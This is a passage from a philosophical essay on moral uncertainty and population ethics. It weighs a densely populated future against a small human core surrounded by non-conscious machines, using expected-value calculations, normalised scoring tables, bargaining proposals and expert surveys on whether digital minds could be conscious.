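All this assumes that we can compare a unit of value on one theory with a unit on another. Greaves and Ord illustrate the difficulty with four people at an average welfare of 50 and sixteen people at an average of 25. The totals are 200 and 400. With equal credence in the total and average views, the larger group has the higher expected value, since it gains 200 on the total scale and loses 25 on the average scale. But we could just as well write the averages as 50 million and 25 million while keeping the totals the same, and then the smaller group has the higher expected value. Several philosophers,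 including Broome, have concluded that comparing units of value across theories is impossible.

One solution is to find cases where two theories agree. The total view and a person-affecting view both count a benefit to someone already alive, so we can give that benefit the same value on each. This doesn't always produce a unique answer, because the result can depend on which unit we give the same value, even when the credences and the facts stay the same. Suppose one life in a million in FILLED is miserable, and that its good lives contain 10³¹ units of welfare and its bad lives −10²⁶. Someone has a credence of 0.8 in the total view and 0.2 in a view on which suffering counts a million times as much as happiness. If we give a unit of happiness the same value on both views, FILLED has an expected value of about −10³¹, and an empty future is better. If we instead give a unit of suffering the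 same value on both, FILLED's expected value is about 8 × 10³⁰.

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series partly written with Fin Moorhouse, finds it plausible that utilitarians and strict negative utilitarians agree about how bad suffering is, which supports the second calculation. His draft estimate is that moral uncertainty should lead us to give bad things like suffering 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things like happiness. If this weight applies only to lives that are bad overall, it is far too small to affect FILLED. If it applies to all suffering, even a weight of 4 would count against both FILLED and CORE, because a life at 10 that includes 5 units of suffering is already worth nothing at a weight of 3.

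### Tiny credences

Another objection is that the rule is fanatical. In Bostrom's example of Pascal's Mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any finite amount of utility you name. You think this is almost certainly a lie, but if you name a large enough reward, handing over the wallet has higher expected utility than keeping it. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the calculation.

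Greaves and Ord reply that following the total view is usually more like insuring a house, because nobody who knows the state of the debate should have a credence in the total and critical-level views much below one per cent, and we routinely act on risks of that size. This is a fair defence of acting on a one per cent credence, but the rule gives the same answer at credences too small for anyone to insure against. Suppose we set one unit of average welfare equal to 1.2 × 10¹¹ units of total welfare, which makes the two views agree about helping people in a population the size of past humanity. In the case where lives in FILLED have a welfare level of 9, a credence of one in 10¹⁹ in the total view would be enough for the rule to favour FILLED over CORE.

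The rule also implies a conclusion similar to the Repugnant Conclusion. For the founder, whose averaged threshold is 0.4, a large enough population of lives at 0.41 would have a higher expected value than any given population of excellent lives. Greaves and Ord concede that this case looks much more like the mugging. They would change the rule only for extreme combinations of low probability and high stakes, though they do not think it unreasonable to reject the rule altogether.

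### Scoring three futures from 0 to 1

We can keep any view from deciding the result just because it assigns larger values by scoring the options on the same scale under every view. The worst available option scores 0, the best scores 1, and the rest fall in between in proportion to their value. The table uses these scores with the founder's credences. We count only humans on the average view and only future lives on the bounded view. We also assume that the same small fraction of lives is miserable in CORE and FILLED.

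| View | Credence | No future minds | CORE | FILLED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.4 | 0 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 1 |
| Critical-level, c = 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 1 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Bounded, K = 10¹² | 0.2 | 0 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Suffering-focused | 0.1 | 1 | almost 1 | 0 |
| **Weighted score** | | **0.10** | **0.48** | **0.90** |

FILLED wins easily, but CORE does much better than it would if the total view dominated. CORE comes second on all five views, and a close second on three of them.

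CORE ranks above FILLED when the credence in the suffering-focused view exceeds the combined credence in the total and critical-level views, plus about 1 per cent of the credence in the average view and 9 per cent of the credence in the bounded view.

| Credences | No future minds | CORE | FILLED |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 0.22 moves from total to suffering-focused | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
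| Total and critical-level fall to 0.05 together, average and bounded rise to 0.425 each | 0.10 | 0.906 | 0.900 |
| Average and bounded 0.5 each, the others zero | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |

The last row shows that CORE needs some support from the suffering-focused view, no matter how much credence the founder gives the average and bounded views.

Changing the details of a view can matter as much as changing the credences. If past mammals count equally on the average view, CORE's original score falls to 0.28, and if K is also 10¹⁵, it falls to 0.10, barely above an empty future. A bounded view that limits good and bad separately favours CORE. If one life in a million is at −100, FILLED comes close to both limits and is worth about 10 − 100 = −90, while CORE is worth about 9. CORE then ranks first on that view, and moving just over 0.1 of credence from the total view to this one would put CORE first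 overall.

The method has a serious defect because irrelevant options can change the result. In the second row of the last table, CORE narrowly beats FILLED. If we add a digital future with 10⁴⁵ lives of the same quality and the same proportion of misery, FILLED becomes tiny by comparison, so it scores almost 0 on the total and critical-level views and almost 1 on the suffering-focused view. The scores become 0.72 for FILLED, 0.70 for CORE and 0.68 for the digital future, so adding an option that ranks last has moved FILLED ahead of CORE.

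A fixed list of all feasible futures would prevent this, but MacAskill and Moorhouse object to that too. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe we can affect is over a billion times larger than people had thought. Anyone who scaled theories by the best and worst feasible futures would then have had to cut the weight of unbounded views to less than a billionth of what it was in choices about benefits of a known size. It is absurd for this discovery to make the total view nearly irrelevant to such choices.

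They find it more plausible to give each theory the same statistical spread (variance) across possible outcomes. The choice of method often decides the answer. In their example, a cautious option has a 90 per cent chance of a common-sense utopia, 5 per cent of a near-best future and 5 per cent of extinction. A bold option has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, 20 per cent of extinction and 10 per cent of a dystopia. With credence split equally among one unbounded and two bounded views, setting extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 strongly favours the cautious option. Equalising the spread favours it slightly, and comparing the theories in pairs favours the bold option. The reliability of the founder's 0.90 for FILLED therefore depends on the scale used.

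### The 99.99 per cent compromise

People who hold different views can also bargain. Shulman and Bostrom consider dividing resources between humans and super-beneficiaries, minds that turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans do. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to the super-beneficiaries, and giving the super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. On the total view, the split is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human perspective, they suggest, it may be over 90 per cent as desirable as giving humans everything, because an economy of digital minds would be much richer than ours. If each side would otherwise face an even chance of getting everything or nothing, both should prefer the split.

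A human share of one ten-thousandth of FILLED's resources could support 10¹⁹ people at a time, so a core of a million would have ten trillion times as much per person as FILLED's inhabitants.

The second part of the claim requires human welfare to level off as resources increase. If welfare rose in proportion to resources, the core's members would get 0.01 per cent of the welfare they could have had with all the resources. If it rose with the square root of resources, they would get 1 per cent. Even if welfare started at 10 and rose by one point with every tenfold increase in resources, they would have 23 instead of 27, or 85 per cent.

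*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for never spelling this argument out. A very productive economy does not by itself show that people would be nearly as well off with a ten-thousandth of it. The critique presumes Shulman and Bostrom are relying on diminishing returns, which Bostrom had questioned in "Astronomical Waste". It does not accuse Bostrom of outright inconsistency, because both claims are tentative.

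The criticism matters for anyone defending a small core. If its members' welfare levels off as they gain resources, they lose little by sharing the universe, but enhancement won't let them match FILLED. If their welfare keeps rising with resources, enhancement might let them match it, but they would have to give up almost everything to share.

Keeping such a deal may be harder than making it. Shulman and Bostrom worry that one party could later violate the other's interests, especially if the humans were vastly outnumbered. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the agreement and will design their successors to do the same. They compare the human share to the protection we give minorities with expensive needs. They also ask whether it is acceptable to engineer someone's preferences so that they consent.

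### A deal about suffering

Dividing resources does much less for someone with a suffering-focused view. If ordinary people filled 99.99 per cent of the supercluster, it would contain 99.99 per cent of FILLED's misery. The two sides would do better to bargain over what kinds of lives to create. Shulman and Bostrom point out that humanity can thrive without producing superhumanly bad lives, and that preventing them is extremely important on the total view and many others. They would include safeguards against such lives in a consensus policy even if humans had to give something up.

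Suppose that, without a deal, FILLED and an empty future are equally likely, and one in a million lives in FILLED is miserable. A total utilitarian then expects half of FILLED's value, and a negative utilitarian expects 5 × 10²³ miserable lives. Now suppose they agree to fill the future but spend a tenth of the resources on preventing misery, which reduces its rate to one life in a trillion. The total utilitarian gets about 90 per cent of FILLED's value, and the number of miserable lives falls to 9 × 10¹⁷, less than 1/500,000 of the number expected without a deal.

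Both gain, although the deal still produces 90 billion times as many miserable lives as CORE. A negative utilitarian who could choose an empty future would have no reason to accept it. Nor would someone who cared only about whether any life of torment occurred, since the deal would make one practically certain, while without it there would be an even chance of avoiding one. Nobody knows whether a tenth of the resources would achieve anything like this much prevention.

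### If the machines might be conscious

So far the founder has been uncertain only about ethics, but the assumption that the machines feel nothing could also be false. The 67 respondents to Caviola and Saad's 2025 survey gave a median estimate of 90 per cent that conscious computers are possible in principle. Their median estimates that such computers would exist were 20 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100.

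Respondents also forecast how quickly the collective welfare capacity of digital minds would grow, assuming the first such mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median time to match human capacity was one year for a thousand humans, two years for a million, five years for a billion and ten years for a trillion. Some respondents expected far slower growth, and the mean for a trillion was almost 500 years even after excluding those who answered "never". On the median forecasts, digital minds would match the capacity of a million-person core in two years and reach a million times that capacity in ten.

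This could happen without anyone intending it. The median respondent thought that people would deliberately create only 37 per cent of the digital minds existing ten years after the first. Most respondents expected the minds' overall welfare to be neutral or positive, but a fifth expected it to be negative, for example because designers would neglect welfare or because training would be painful.

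Other surveys asked different questions. According to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers received 247 responses from people recruited through two consciousness conferences. Asked which groups have some conscious members, 6 per cent selected current AI systems and 39 per cent selected future ones. The question had no option for the undecided, so someone who thought conscious AI had a 40 per cent chance might well have selected neither. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) reports a survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public, with median estimates of 25 to 30 per cent for the chance that AI with subjective experience will exist by 2034. Caviola and Saad recommend this survey as a complement to their own because its sample of AI researchers was larger and more representative.

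Even a small chance that the machines around the core are conscious could outweigh the value of the core itself. Suppose the machines use all of FILLED's resources and have a 1 per cent chance of containing as many conscious lives as FILLED. On the total view, they add 10²⁹ to the expected value if those lives are at 10, and subtract 10²⁹ if they are at −10. The core's own 10¹⁴ is negligible in either case. On a suffering-focused view, the core might lose its main advantage, which was having so few beings who could suffer. Its founders would have good reason to follow Hoel's advice and build machines to which no theory of consciousness applies, or to leave most of the stars alone until they understood consciousness better.

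They might have to decide before then. *Digital minds governance*, based on interviews with 29 experts between February and April 2026, assumes that society will face many such decisions while the nature of consciousness is still disputed.

### Starting small and keeping the power to grow

A small core that can grow later is easier to correct than a universe that is already full. If its members conclude that FILLED would be better, they can create the extra people. If 10²³ people already exist and a strict suffering-focused view turns out to be right, nobody can undo what they have suffered, and killing them would be gravely wrong on most views. They could stop having children, but so many people seem unlikely to agree to that.

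The founders could keep the population at a million for a thousand years while they study the question. On the total view, the delay loses only a millionth of FILLED's value. If they are certain to learn which view is right and can still act on it, waiting scores almost 1 on the founder's scale, compared with 0.90 for filling the supercluster at once. If they get stuck with CORE, waiting scores 0.48. Waiting is therefore better as long as the risk of getting stuck is below about 19 per cent. If they have only a one-in-ten chance of settling the question, and would otherwise build FILLED, the risk must be below about 2 per cent for waiting to be better.

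These thresholds have the same defects as the scale they come from. Someone already convinced of the total view would have no reason to wait for more philosophical work, though they might still wait for safety reasons.

Caviola and Saad asked about a more immediate delay, a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040. Of the 65 people who answered, only eight thought it would be bad. Supporters said it would allow time for better science and institutions while sacrificing little. Critics said that computing power would keep accumulating during the pause, so digital minds might arrive suddenly and in vast numbers when it ended. The pause might also become permanent, which would be a great loss if those minds would have had good lives.

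Both dangers apply to a small core. Its machines could keep expanding while its population stayed the same size, so a later decision to grow might take effect too quickly for anyone to notice mistakes. Its members might also come to like having the universe to themselves, and each would have a personal interest in not sharing it, so a thousand years of their reflection might not be impartial.

MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a society that can guide itself towards a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. It would plausibly have very low existential risk, room for many moral views, thoughtful ways of making major decisions and many futures still open. A million people could meet that description, but only if they kept the ability to change course. MacAskill lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open. For instance, the core's population limit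 could expire every century unless its members voted to renew it. This would work only if the machines obeyed the new vote over the old instructions.
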